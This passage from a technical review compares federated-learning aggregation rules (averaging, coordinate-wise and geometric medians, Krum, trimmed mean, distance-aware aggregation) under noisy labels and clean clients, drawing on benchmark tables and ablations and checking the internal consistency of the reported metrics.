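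| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 1.0 | Mixed, to 40% | 41.88 | 37.01 | 44.65 | 14.98 |
| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 0.5 | Pairflip, to 40% | 43.43 | 31.89 | 42.53 | 7.59 |

On CIFAR-10, RFA beats averaging in six of the twelve settings and trails it by 0.35 points on average. On CIFAR-100 it wins five, ties one and loses six, with an average lead of 0.06 points. The two never differ by more than about three points, so these results give no reason to prefer one over the other.

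The coordinate-wise median is much less consistent. On CIFAR-10 it beats averaging in five settings, including all three with noise up to 80%, where it also beats RFA. But it trails averaging by a mean of 2.7 points across the CIFAR-10 settings, mostly because of two bad results with shards. On CIFAR-100 it trails averaging in all twelve settings, by a mean of 13.2 points. The gap grows as the clients' data become more different, from 6.4 points with Dirichlet 1.0 to 10.9 with Dirichlet 0.5 and 22.4 with shards.

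Krum scores 37 points lower than averaging on CIFAR-10 and 28 points lower on CIFAR-100. With shards on CIFAR-100, it scores between 1.2% and 1.5%, hardly better than random guessing.

The trimmed mean also loses in all 24 settings. It should score between averaging and the median, and on CIFAR-100 it does in 11 of 12 settings. On CIFAR-10 it scores below both in 11 of 12, which the formulas don't explain. The trimmed mean is therefore a less reliable substitute for the coordinate-wise median than its definition suggests, which weakens any inference about the median from the label-poisoning experiments.

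### Text, human errors and web labels

*FNBench* also covers AGNews, which contains news texts in four topics with synthetic label noise, and CIFAR-10-N and CIFAR-100-N, where the wrong labels come from human annotators. The table gives F1 in percent, except for Clothing1M, where it gives the accuracy of the best round.

| Data | Setting | Averaging | Median | RFA | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
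| AGNews | Symmetric, to 40% | 63.13 | 62.96 | 65.12 | 45.65 |
| AGNews | Symmetric, to 80% | 58.77 | 60.72 | 61.43 | 42.61 |
| AGNews | Pairflip, to 40% | 59.59 | 61.26 | 61.32 | 44.33 |
| AGNews | Mixed, to 40% | 59.52 | 63.27 | 64.12 | 46.78 |
| CIFAR-10-N | Same class mix | 88.38 | 85.94 | 88.24 | 75.55 |
| CIFAR-10-N | Shards | 64.10 | 33.15 | 62.94 | 15.12 |
| CIFAR-10-N | Dirichlet 0.5 | 72.96 | 71.09 | 75.71 | 29.94 |
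| CIFAR-100-N | Same class mix | 57.16 | 50.66 | 57.08 | 34.43 |
| CIFAR-100-N | Shards | 44.22 | 33.56 | 44.37 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-100-N | Dirichlet 0.5 | 55.56 | 43.72 | 56.21 | 11.30 |
| Clothing1M | Random split | 69.26 | 69.00 | 69.23 | 67.32 |

RFA does best on AGNews, where it beats averaging in all four settings, by 1.7 to 4.6 points. The coordinate-wise median beats averaging in three of them. FedProx scores within half a point of RFA in all four settings, although it still averages the models and only adds a penalty to local training that grows as a client's model moves away from the global one. RFA's gain on AGNews may therefore come from limiting how far clients drift apart, whatever the cause, and not from resisting wrong labels in particular.

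With human errors, RFA wins four of the eight settings and leads averaging by a mean of 0.2 points. The coordinate-wise median loses all eight, by a mean of 9.4 points, and scores about half as much as averaging on CIFAR-10-N with shards.

On Clothing1M, averaging, RFA and the median are within 0.3 points of one another, but this test is poorly suited to distinguishing them. Jiang and colleagues divided a million images at random among 100 clients. With 10,000 images each, the clients should have nearly the same class mix and noise rate, although the paper describes the split as non-IID. All methods also start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and train for only 40 rounds, with five clients per round.

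RFA beats averaging in 19 of the 37 settings, ties in one and loses in 17. The coordinate-wise median wins in eight, and Krum and the trimmed mean win in none.

### Why RFA stays close to averaging

In theory, RFA and averaging should nearly tie here, because RFA stays close to the mean unless some models are clearly further out than the others. *FNBench* has no separate group of bad clients, and differences in class mix push clean models apart too. The ten client models in a round are therefore probably about equally far out, which would give them similar weights in RFA. The benchmark doesn't report the distances or the weights, so this is an inference.

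The human-error tests with the same class mix on every client are a cleaner check. Each client has 500 randomly chosen images, and most clients' noise rates should be within about two points of 40%. The clients are nearly interchangeable, so a rule has no bad client to remove and can only lose precision. RFA loses about 0.1 points on both datasets, while the coordinate-wise median loses 2.4 on CIFAR-10-N and 6.5 on CIFAR-100-N. This matches the efficiency calculation for the two medians. Of the benchmark's results, these also come closest to measuring what a rule loses when every client is clean, although the labels here are very noisy.

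### Why the coordinate-wise median fails on CIFAR-100

This is probably because few clients in a round hold any given class. Clients with pictures of a class raise that class's score on those pictures, while clients without them only lower it. If most clients lack the class, the middle value of the relevant parameters comes from clients without the class. The coordinate-wise median can then discard the whole class, as it discarded each client's change in the three-client example.

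The shard split lets us estimate how often this happens. On CIFAR-10, an average of about four of the ten clients in a round hold a given class, and at least half of the clients hold it in roughly 39% of rounds. On CIFAR-100, the average is below two, and at least half hold the class in only about 2% of rounds. The median should therefore have great difficulty learning most CIFAR-100 classes, which is consistent with its F1 of 6% to 11% with shards. RFA avoids this problem because it gives each client one weight for all its parameters, so a client with rare classes still contributes all of its changes.

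The type of noise may matter too. On CIFAR-10 with shards, the median scores 3.7 points below averaging under symmetric noise up to 40%, but 16.1 points below under pairflip noise. Symmetric noise gives a typical client about eleven wrong labels in each of the other classes, so no class is missing from its labels. Pairflip noise leaves many classes missing. On CIFAR-100, symmetric noise gives a client only about one wrong label per class, and the median does badly under every type of noise.

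This explanation is incomplete. If the shards were the same as in the synthetic tests, the median should have lost more on CIFAR-100-N than on CIFAR-10-N, but it lost 10.7 points on CIFAR-100-N and 31.0 on CIFAR-10-N.

### Why Krum fails almost everywhere

Jiang and colleagues attribute Krum's low scores to its use of a single client's model. A rough calculation supports this explanation. With shards on CIFAR-10, the chosen client has about four classes. If its model classified those four perfectly and spread all other images evenly over them, each of the four would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%, for an F1 of 57%, and the other six would score zero. The average F1 over all ten classes would be 23%. Krum's actual scores in these settings range from 12% to 20%.

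This failure can occur without wrong labels, and it should be smaller when one client's data are representative of all clients' data. Krum trails averaging by 49 points on CIFAR-10-N with shards, but by 13 when all clients have the same class mix. On Clothing1M, where each client has 10,000 images instead of 500 and training starts from a pretrained network, the gap is 1.9 points.

### When noise is heavy

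Heavier noise should favour the robust rules, because there is more harm to prevent. Comparing each rule with itself as the maximum symmetric noise rises from 40% to 80% tests this, and partly removes the effect of any F1 the rule loses regardless of noise. On CIFAR-10, mean F1 over the three splits falls by 19.6 points with averaging, 18.7 with RFA and 14.3 with the coordinate-wise median. The median therefore resists the extra noise better than averaging, by about five points.

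On CIFAR-100, averaging loses 12.8 points, RFA loses 14.6 and the median loses 9.3. The median's smaller loss is less impressive here because it started from a lower score. In all three splits, it keeps a smaller share of its original score than averaging does.

Even where the median beats plain averaging, a change in local training can help much more. Another method in the benchmark keeps plain averaging but replaces the usual loss function with symmetric cross-entropy, which is less sensitive to labels that contradict the model's predictions. In the three heavy-noise settings on CIFAR-10, this raises F1 by 9 to 16 points over FedAvg, while the median raises it by 2 to 5. With symmetric noise of only up to 40%, symmetric cross-entropy lowers F1 by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

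Jiang and colleagues found that noisy labels made the network use fewer dimensions of its internal representation, so they also tested a loss term that encourages it to use more. With Dirichlet 1.0 and symmetric noise up to 40%, the term raised averaging by 2.3 points, the median by 1.4 and RFA by 0.5. This doubled averaging's lead over RFA from 1.8 to 3.6 points. The ranking of the rules can depend on how the clients train between rounds.

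### The effect of local training steps

The clearest sign of this dependence comes from a test of batch sizes on CIFAR-10, with Dirichlet 1.0 and symmetric noise up to 40%. An average-sized client takes about 80 training steps per round with batches of 32, 40 with 64 and 20 with 128. The scores are F1 in percent.

| Rule | Batch 32 | Batch 64 | Batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 79.51 | 73.43 | 64.34 |
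| Median | 73.46 | 70.45 | 64.33 |
| RFA | 74.55 | 71.63 | 65.87 |
| Krum | 48.32 | 25.89 | 29.08 |

RFA trails averaging by 5.0 points with the smallest batches and leads it by 1.5 with the largest. The median trails averaging by 6.1 points with the smallest batches and matches it with the largest. A plausible reason is that clients take more steps with smaller batches, so clean clients' models move further apart and the medians discard more useful differences. But batch size also affects how far training has progressed after 120 rounds, and these results come from only one setting.

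Averaging with batches of 32 is the best option in the table by almost five points. RFA scores highest at a batch size of 128, but every rule except Krum has its lowest score at that size.

Larger networks don't help the medians either. Averaging leads RFA by 1.8 points with ResNet-18, 3.9 with ResNet-34 and 4.1 with ResNet-50. Its lead over the coordinate-wise median grows from 3.0 to 4.9 points.

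### How far the numbers can be trusted

Small differences in these tables mean little because each score averages only three seeds and has no measure of spread. Krum's score for one setting is 34.10 in the main results and 25.89 in the batch-size test, although the stated data, noise and batch size are the same. The other rules' scores for that setting match to within about 0.1 points, so Krum may be unstable. Even so, RFA's mean differences from averaging, 0.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on CIFAR-100, are too small to support a ranking.

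A bigger problem is that the synthetic tests have no run without wrong labels. The comparison of light and heavy noise suggests that the coordinate-wise median has some resistance to noise but also a large loss in performance that doesn't depend on the noise. The size of that loss in these settings is still unknown. For RFA, a near-tie could mean that it does almost nothing, or that a small benefit and a small loss cancel out.

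The gradual rise in noise across clients also disadvantages the robust rules, most of which rely on a clean majority. Only about a quarter of clients have a noise rate below 10% when the maximum is 40%, and about an eighth when it is 80%. A federation of mostly careful hospitals and a few careless ones might give different results. Jiang and colleagues list the share of clients in each round as another open question, because every synthetic test draws ten out of 100.

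Jiang, Wen and colleagues reused this design a month later to test a new method and reached a similar conclusion. With noise up to 40%, they found FedAvg, Median and RFA surprisingly robust compared with more complicated methods. This is weak confirmation because the two papers share a lead author, the same data and noise, and most settings.

### Distance-aware aggregation inside larger methods

*FNBench* tests DaAgg only as part of FedNoRo, the method Wu and colleagues designed it for, and FedELC, which builds on FedNoRo and also corrects labels during training. Both methods change local training as well as aggregation.

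FedNoRo and FedELC do well as complete methods. FedNoRo beats FedAvg in nine of the twelve synthetic settings on CIFAR-10, by 4.8 points on average, and in ten of the twelve on CIFAR-100, by 2.2 points. FedELC beats it in eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10, by 6.6 points on average. With symmetric noise up to 80% and either Dirichlet split, both methods gain about 13 points over FedAvg on CIFAR-10, far more than either median does.

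The human-error results suggest that much of this gain comes from local training. On CIFAR-10-N, FedNoRo leads FedAvg by 13.0 points with shards but trails it by 1.3 when all clients have the same class mix. On CIFAR-100-N, it leads by 8.5 points with shards but trails by 6.0 with Dirichlet 0.5. FedNoRo's logit adjustment has the most to correct when clients hold only a few classes, as they do with shards. Removing noisy clients is a less likely source of the gain, because no group of clients was deliberately made noisier than the rest.

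### Comparisons from 2026

Four more recent comparisons include FedAvg but not the coordinate-wise median, RFA or Krum. Three of them also include FedNoRo, so they add some evidence on the full method that DaAgg is part of.

Peng, Zeng and colleagues compared their method with fifteen others, using 20 clients that all take part in every round. *FedRG* uses ten clients with very different class mixes. In the synthetic tests of both papers, 40% of each client's labels are wrong. *FedCova* (Zhong, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) instead corrupts labels at between 40% and 80% of clients and leaves the others clean. The table shows accuracy in percent, with symmetric noise in the last five rows.

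| Source and data | Wrong labels | FedAvg | FedNoRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng, Zeng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40% on every client | 72.77 | 66.92 |
| Peng, Zeng and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 40% on every client | 40.67 | 42.52 |
| Peng, Zeng and colleagues, CIFAR-10-N | Human errors | 69.11 | 65.53 |
| *FedRG*, CIFAR-10 | 40% on every client, among all classes | 42.58 | 40.13 |
| *FedRG*, CIFAR-10 | 40% on every client, among its own classes | 34.20 | 43.44 |
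| Zhong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50% on 40% of clients | 72.43 | 81.51 |
| Zhong and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 50% on 40% of clients | 57.70 | 62.20 |
| Zhong and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 50% on 80% of clients | 38.49 | 24.43 |

FedNoRo gains most reliably when a majority of clients are clean, as its detection stage assumes. If every client is equally noisy, the detection stage still divides them into two groups, and DaAgg then reduces the weight of clients that are no worse than the rest. This may explain part of the 5.9-point loss on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Peng, Zeng and colleagues, although FedNoRo's changes to local training could also be responsible. FedELC scored 76.54% in the same test, higher than FedAvg.

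With 80% of clients noisy, FedNoRo falls 14 points behind FedAvg on CIFAR-100 but stays 8 to 16 points ahead on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues observe in their review that its grouping of clients can become unstable under severe noise because it relies on their losses. Zhong and colleagues report an extreme case on CIFAR-10, with 60% of clients noisy and 70% of those clients' labels wrong in an asymmetric pattern. FedNoRo's accuracy over the last five rounds averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 38 points, while FedAvg's averaged 43% with a standard deviation of 18 points.

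Results from different papers can disagree even on the same data. On Clothing1M, FedNoRo beats FedAvg by 1.3 points in *FNBench* but trails it by 4.7 in tests by Zhong and colleagues. FedAvg scores 69% in one and 41% in the other. Zhong and colleagues gave clients different class mixes, while *FNBench* split the data randomly, so its clients all have nearly the same mix. A new method's lead over a published FedAvg score therefore means little unless both methods were tested under the same conditions.

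The fourth comparison covers medical image segmentation, where a model outlines organs or tumours and a wrong label is a badly drawn outline. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) compares FedAvg with four methods designed for noisy or heterogeneous clients on six datasets, most with outlines by several raters. The noisy training labels are usually one rater's outline picked at random, and the clean labels are a consensus of the raters or an expert's outline. FedSelect, which chooses training examples and weights clients by how useful they appear, was the strongest overall, and FedAvg was a competitive baseline.

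Unlike the synthetic tests of *FNBench*, this benchmark includes a scenario in which all clients are clean and another in which roughly half are clean and half noisy. Running the medians on it would therefore measure both how much performance they lose when all clients are clean and how well they resist realistic errors. Krum would be harder to test because its guarantee against even one bad client requires at least five clients. The federations have only three to five, and only one of the six datasets provides five.

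## Experiments that change only the aggregation rule

Benchmarks compare the rules in ordinary federated training, but they test DaAgg only as part of larger methods. To isolate a rule's contribution, researchers need an ablation, in which they retrain a complete method with one part removed or replaced. Most ablations in this field only switch between DaAgg and averaging, but in one, researchers tried four rules in the same method.

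### Four rules inside one label-correcting method

Jiang, Wen and colleagues ran this test on MaskedOptim, their method for correcting labels during training. After 30 warm-up rounds out of 120, the server uses FedNoRo's detection stage to flag clients that appear to have noisy labels. The other clients keep training as before. Each flagged client keeps an estimate of every example's true label and updates it along with the model. One part of its training objective rewards confident predictions, and a mask restricts that part to the 80% of examples in each batch with the smallest loss, which are the most likely to have correct labels. Before uploading, a flagged client also blends its model with the global model it received, giving its own model 80% of the weight, so it sends only four fifths of its change. The server then takes a geometric median of the uploaded models.

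The ablation's scores for the full method match its main result on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise up to 40% and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The set-up otherwise follows *FNBench*, again with three seeds. All scores are in percent:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 73.43 | 71.31 | 72.33 | 72.41 |
| Averaging | 72.62 | 71.75 | 71.46 | 71.74 |
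| DaAgg | 72.86 | 70.09 | 69.48 | 70.10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 69.84 | 65.44 | 65.75 | 65.43 |

The geometric median has the highest accuracy, 0.67 points above averaging, 2.31 above DaAgg and 6.98 above the coordinate-wise median. Averaging has the highest recall, although it should be impossible on this test set for different methods to lead on the two metrics.

### The winning row fails a consistency check

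CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images of each of its ten classes. The mean of the ten recalls is therefore the total number of correct answers divided by 10,000, which is the accuracy. The two remain equal when averaged over seeds or rounds.

F1 allows a second check, because a macro-averaged F1 can't exceed the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall and usually falls clearly below it. The table shows both checks in percentage points and includes a run that keeps the geometric median but removes the mask.

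| Run | Accuracy minus recall | Harmonic mean minus F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Geometric median, no mask | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| Averaging | −0.01 | 0.72 |
| DaAgg | 0.01 | 1.97 |
| Coordinate-wise median | −0.01 | 1.82 |

Four rows satisfy the equality up to rounding, but the best-scoring row is off by more than a point. Its F1 is also suspicious because it equals the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. That happens only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same in every class. On a balanced test set, the model would then have to predict all classes equally often, which would make macro precision equal to macro recall. In this row they differ by 2.1 points.

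The winning row's scores may have been computed differently from those in the other rows of its table. *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had introduced FedELC, the method MaskedOptim builds on, a year earlier. In all four rows of that paper's ablation, accuracy exceeds recall by 0.14 to 0.31 points, and F1 matches the harmonic mean of precision and recall to within about 0.02. If the winning row's F1 was calculated from its precision and recall, it isn't comparable with the other F1 scores in its table. If it were as far below the harmonic mean as those scores are, it would be between 70.4% and 71.6%, about level with averaging or behind it.

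The geometric median's lead over averaging is therefore not established. If the reported recall is correct, averaging leads by about 0.4 points of accuracy, but if the reported accuracy is correct, the geometric median leads by 0.7. The check leaves only the geometric median's 0.8-point lead in precision unchanged.

Even if the row is correct, there is some doubt about what caused the result. MaskedOptim's geometric median ignores data size, and a Dirichlet split gives clients different amounts of data, so swapping the aggregation rules probably also changed how clients were weighted.

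### The coordinate-wise median loses most of the method's benefit

The coordinate-wise median clearly trails averaging, by 6.3 points of accuracy, and both rows pass the check. The same paper also tested the two rules in plain federated training with the same data and noise, where averaging had a recall of 62.96% and the median was slightly higher at 63.67%. MaskedOptim's other parts therefore raised recall by 8.8 points with averaging but only 1.8 with the median.

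With the median, precision is 4.4 points higher than recall, compared with 0.9 points for averaging. On a balanced test set, precision exceeds recall when a model predicts some classes too rarely but is usually right when it does. The larger gap suggests that the median produces such a model.

Logit adjustment may be part of the reason. With it, a client judged clean barely lowers the score of a class missing from its data. Under averaging, clients that have the class can then raise its score with little to offset their changes. The median can still discard those changes, as it probably did on CIFAR-100. The paper reports no results by class, so this explanation is a guess.

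### Distance-aware aggregation on medical images

Wu and colleagues tested DaAgg under conditions that suit it much better. Some of their 20 clients have clean labels and the others have noisy ones. On the brain scans, eight clients each have 30 to 50% wrong labels, and on the skin images, twelve each have 50 to 70%. All clients use logit adjustment, so the first three rows below differ only in how the server handles the noisy clients' models. The last two rows add distillation, in which noisy clients learn partly from the global model's predictions. Scores are balanced accuracy in percent, for the best round and averaged over the last ten rounds.

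| Treatment | Brain, best | Brain, last ten | Skin, best | Skin, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 66.60 | 63.90 | 61.20 | 56.11 |
| Dropping noisy clients | 69.67 | 68.07 | 64.94 | 59.17 |
| DaAgg | 69.32 | 68.18 | 65.72 | 58.60 |
| Averaging, distillation | 64.53 | 64.01 | 60.79 | 43.57 |
| DaAgg, distillation | 70.69 | 70.14 | 66.00 | 60.65 |

Without distillation, DaAgg raises the best score by 2.7 points on the brain scans and 4.5 on the skin images. With clean labels, averaging with logit adjustment reached 73.56% and 72.55%. DaAgg therefore recovers about 40% of the drop in score caused by the wrong labels on each dataset.

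DaAgg's effect is larger with distillation, at 6.2 and 5.2 points. Wu and colleagues explain that when noisy clients damage the global model, its mistakes become training targets for those clients. Under plain averaging, distillation lowers the best score on both datasets, and on the skin images the late average falls to 43.57%. DaAgg improves the global model that supplies these targets, so its benefit can build up from round to round. The larger gain therefore applies to DaAgg combined with distillation, and it overstates what a server would get from changing the aggregation rule alone.

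The paper does not report how much results vary between runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation because DaAgg beats averaging by at least 2.5 points in all eight comparisons.

### Does the distance matter, or only the detection?

Dropping the noisy clients does about as well as DaAgg without distillation. Each is ahead in two of the four columns, never by more than 0.8 points. Both rely on the same detection stage, so most of DaAgg's gain could come from identifying the noisy clients rather than from measuring their distance. Giving every flagged client the same reduced weight would test this, but none of these ablations does so.

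Dropping clients can also lower accuracy, depending on how much data is lost with them. In *FedSIR*'s tests on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, seven of ten clients are noisy. Training without them gives 78.70% accuracy, whatever their noise rate. Plain averaging over all ten clients gives 83.14% when the noisy clients have 30% wrong labels, 80.78% at 50%, 77.35% at 60% and 40.24% at 90%. Keeping the noisy clients at full weight was therefore better than dropping them even when half of their labels were wrong, at least when dropping them meant losing 70% of the clients.

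Excluding noisy clients helps at higher noise rates. *OCT-FedSIR* (Gholami, Ali and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same method to retinal scans and averaged its results over 117 combinations of dataset, noise and heterogeneity, with noise rates from 30 to 90%. Plain averaging reached a mean accuracy of 64.02%, dropping the noisy clients 77.43%, and keeping them with corrected labels 86.73%. However, dropping them was better than correcting their labels on one of the three datasets when clients were very different from one another and asymmetric noise was severe.

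DaAgg can reduce the weight of flagged clients but does not drop them. If 12 of 20 equally large clients are flagged, as in the skin-image test with perfect detection, those 12 together keep between 36% and 60% of the total weight.

### Measuring distance between losses instead of models

*FedNDA* (Kieu, Fonbonne and colleagues, 2025) keeps FedNoRo's detection and local training almost unchanged but replaces the distance used in aggregation. The server compares a flagged client's average loss on each class with the clean clients' average, using the earth mover's distance (the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another). It then converts this distance into a weight as DaAgg does.

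The server computes these weights once, after the warm-up, while DaAgg measures distances again in every round. A flagged client therefore keeps its reduced weight even if its model improves. But the weights don't depend on the models, so this rule, unlike DaAgg, could work with secure aggregation.

As written, the formula requires the two loss vectors to have the same total, but a noisy client's vector and the clean average generally have different totals. Rescaling them to equal totals would discard the overall level of the loss, so a client with twice the normal loss on every class would look perfectly clean. In the paper's plot, the scores follow the clients' true noise rates closely, so the code may handle unequal totals differently. Euclidean distance between the loss vectors did nearly as well.

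The table compares the full methods with no noisy clients and with 40% of clients noisy, at noise rates of 30 to 50%. The CIFAR-10 tests use two optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter changes. Scores are percentages.

| Data | FedNoRo, clean | FedNDA, clean | FedNoRo, noisy | FedNDA, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 81.95 | 84.99 | 80.78 | 84.38 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 86.94 | 87.39 | 86.05 | 86.13 |
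| Brain scans | 73.59 | 73.81 | 70.69 | 71.17 |

With the SGD optimiser, FedNDA leads by 3.6 points when some clients are noisy and by 3.0 when none are, so better handling of noisy clients can explain only about 0.6 points of the lead. With Adam, adding noisy clients shrinks the lead from 0.45 to 0.08 points. In the SGD test, FedAvg scored 0.4 points higher with noisy clients than without them, so differences of this size may be chance.

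FedNDA also ignores data size when it weights clients. Kieu and colleagues didn't test the new weights separately from the rest of the method, and they took the competing methods' brain-scan scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. Their results therefore don't show that distance between losses works better than distance between models.

### Why distance-aware aggregation helps in some studies and hurts in another

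The effect of DaAgg varies in both size and direction across ablations. The table shows the score with DaAgg minus the score with averaging, in percentage points. The score is balanced accuracy in the best round for Wu and colleagues, and accuracy for the others.

| Source | Data | Corrects labels? | Effect of DaAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Brain scans | No | +2.72 |
| Wu and colleagues | Skin images | No | +4.52 |
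| Jiang, Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Yes | +0.60 |
| *FedSIR*, 30–50% noise | CIFAR-10 | Yes | −0.44 to −0.05 |
| *FedSIR*, 60–90% noise | CIFAR-10 | Yes | +0.27 to +0.78 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Retinal scans | Yes | +0.52 |
| Jiang, Wen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Yes | −1.64 |

Label correction most clearly separates the larger gains from the smaller ones. The only gains above one point come from the method that leaves wrong labels in place. If flagged clients correct most of their wrong labels, reducing their weight wastes data that are now fairly good. In the retinal experiments, relabelling cut the average share of wrong labels at noisy clients from 60% to between 12% and 20% under symmetric noise. Removing relabelling in those experiments lowered performance by 7.26 points, 14 times the drop from removing DaAgg.

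The results in *FedSIR* fit this explanation. DaAgg slightly lowers accuracy at moderate noise and raises it at 60% noise and above, where more errors presumably survive correction. *FedSIR* describes DaAgg as a safeguard against highly corrupted updates. But each difference is small. The stated uncertainty of about 0.7 points per score matches the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, so it probably excludes variation between training runs. Neither *FedSIR* nor the retinal study tested removing both relabelling and DaAgg, which would show directly whether one makes the other unnecessary.

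How noise is distributed across clients also affects how much DaAgg can gain. If DaAgg reduced every noisy client to its minimum weight, the weighted share of wrong labels would fall from 16% to about 8% on the brain scans and from 36% to 21% on the skin images. In the MaskedOptim test, noise rises gradually from client to client and averages 20%. Even if the server flags exactly the noisier half and gives them the minimum weight, the share falls only to about 15%, before any label correction. DaAgg therefore has less to gain there, but it still reduces the influence of half the clients.

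Class imbalance may also favour DaAgg on the medical images. Suppose a disease makes up 2% of the images and 40% of all other images have wrong labels. If one in twenty of those wrong labels names the rare disease, its class gains about as many wrong examples as there are images of the disease. Removing those errors would raise balanced accuracy considerably. CIFAR-10 has no rare classes overall. The comparison can't separate this effect from that of label correction, because FedNoRo's tests differ from MaskedOptim's in both class balance and label correction.

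Detecting noisy clients more accurately doesn't guarantee a large gain. Gholami and colleagues identified them perfectly in every condition, yet DaAgg added only half a point. Where noise rises gradually, there is no true boundary between clean and noisy clients to detect.

None of this explains why DaAgg helps FedELC and hurts MaskedOptim. The two methods correct labels in nearly the same way, and both tests sample ten of 100 clients per round and use CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise up to 40%. Label correction, client sampling and balanced classes can't by themselves explain the opposite effects, because both tests share them.

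One difference is heterogeneity. FedELC's ablation scores match its main result for a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, while MaskedOptim's match its result for 0.5, a more heterogeneous split. When clients differ more, a flagged client is more likely to hold classes that few others in the round have, so lowering its weight harms the model more. MaskedOptim's scores give this some support. DaAgg has slightly higher precision than averaging but 1.7 points lower recall, which again suggests that the model neglects some classes. Drawing only ten clients per round makes the problem worse. If half of all clients are flagged, about 5% of rounds include at most two clients judged clean, so the nearest clean model may come from a client with quite different data. In FedNoRo's tests, by contrast, every round includes all 20 clients, and nearly every client has nearly every class.

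MaskedOptim's blending step, which FedELC lacks, may also matter because it already shrinks a flagged client's change to 80% of its original size. DaAgg can then reduce the client's weight to 37% of normal, which leaves about 29% of the client's original influence before the server rescales the weights.

The papers also define DaAgg differently. Jiang, Sun and colleagues define the distance as that to the nearest client selected for the round, clean or noisy, so two flagged clients with similar errors could keep most of their weight. MaskedOptim's ablation cites both this version and the original. The formula in *FedSIR* omits the division by the largest distance, which could push the weights of flagged clients close to zero.

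The loss in MaskedOptim may also be partly chance, since it comes from one setting with three seeds and no measure of spread. In the same paper's main results, FedELC, which uses DaAgg without the mask or the blending, has a recall of 71.21%, compared with 70.09% for MaskedOptim with DaAgg. Either the added parts work badly with DaAgg, or scores in this setup can differ by a point for other reasons. DaAgg is worth trying when the server doesn't correct labels and has a distinct group of noisy clients. With label correction, the expected effect is within about a point of zero and could be a gain or a loss.

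## Experiments that vary the share of corrupted clients from zero upward

None of the ablations runs the medians or Krum on clean clients, but other experiments start with no corrupted clients and then add some. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use small models, so their exact scores are outdated, but the aggregation rules have not changed.

### No corrupted clients

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a digit classifier on MNIST with no corrupted clients. Their settings list 24 clients (the main text says 20), each sending one gradient per round. In one version, all clients have the same class mix. In another, each digit has about half as many images as the one before, so the most common digit has 500 times as many as the rarest. They sorted these images by digit and gave each client an equal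 slice.

Another test splits balanced digits, again sorted, across 20 clients and adds five that copy a clean client's gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues designed this as an attack, but every gradient that reaches the server comes from correctly labelled data, so the test also measures how much accuracy a rule loses when one kind of clean client is over-represented. The table shows accuracy in percent. The runs in the last column were much shorter, so its scores can be compared only with each other.

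| Rule | Same class mix | Sorted, unequal classes | Sorted, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.79 | 98.75 | 92.73 |
| RFA | 98.62 | 82.60 | 78.93 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 64.27 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 37.33 |

When clients are alike, RFA loses 0.2 points and the coordinate-wise median loses 1.1. Efficiency theory predicts this order. When each client holds mostly one digit, RFA loses 16 points and the median loses 18, even though no labels are wrong. Krum loses 9, but its standard deviation across runs is almost 5 points.

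Clients with rare classes lose the most. About half of all the images show the most common digit, a quarter the next and an eighth the third. Of the 24 clients, roughly twelve hold only the first digit, six only the second and three only the third, while the last two clients hold all six of the rarest digits. A model that perfectly recognised only the two most common digits would score 75%, and one that recognised the top three would score 87.5%. The medians' scores lie between these values, and Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that models trained with the robust rules learned only the top two or three classes.

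Accuracy understates this failure because the test set has the same imbalance as the training set. A model that recognises three of the ten digits has a balanced accuracy of 30%.

In the same paper's minimal example, an odd number of clients each hold either $-1$ or $+1$, split almost evenly. The mean is close to 0, but both medians and Krum return the slightly more common value. With 21 clients, the squared distance between that value and the mean is 0.91 times the variance, close to the maximum of 1 for either median on clean data.

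*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) reports a broader test with 20 clients that all take part in every round. Clients send either a single gradient or the result of 50 local steps. The different class mixes come from a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.1, which leaves each client without some classes. The table shows accuracy in percent with no corrupted clients.

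| Data and class mix | Local work | Averaging | Median | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same | One gradient | 97.13 | 96.07 | 95.97 | 96.04 |
| MNIST, same | 50 steps | 98.13 | 98.08 | 95.24 | 95.23 |
| CIFAR-10, same | One gradient | 82.35 | 78.78 | 63.25 | 67.47 |
| CIFAR-10, same | 50 steps | 80.19 | 80.74 | 72.93 | 72.04 |
| MNIST, different | One gradient | 96.70 | 80.10 | 57.59 | 78.57 |
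| MNIST, different | 50 steps | 96.87 | 89.85 | 46.64 | 73.06 |
| CIFAR-10, different | One gradient | 81.15 | 10.00 | 17.09 | 10.00 |
| CIFAR-10, different | 50 steps | 63.35 | 57.62 | 27.95 | 27.09 |

Random guessing scores 10%. With no corrupted clients, the trimmed mean seems to trim nothing, which would make it identical to averaging, yet their scores differ by 0.2 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. This gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance, so the median's half-point lead in the fourth row is probably chance too. When clients have different class mixes, all three robust rules lose far more than 0.6 points.

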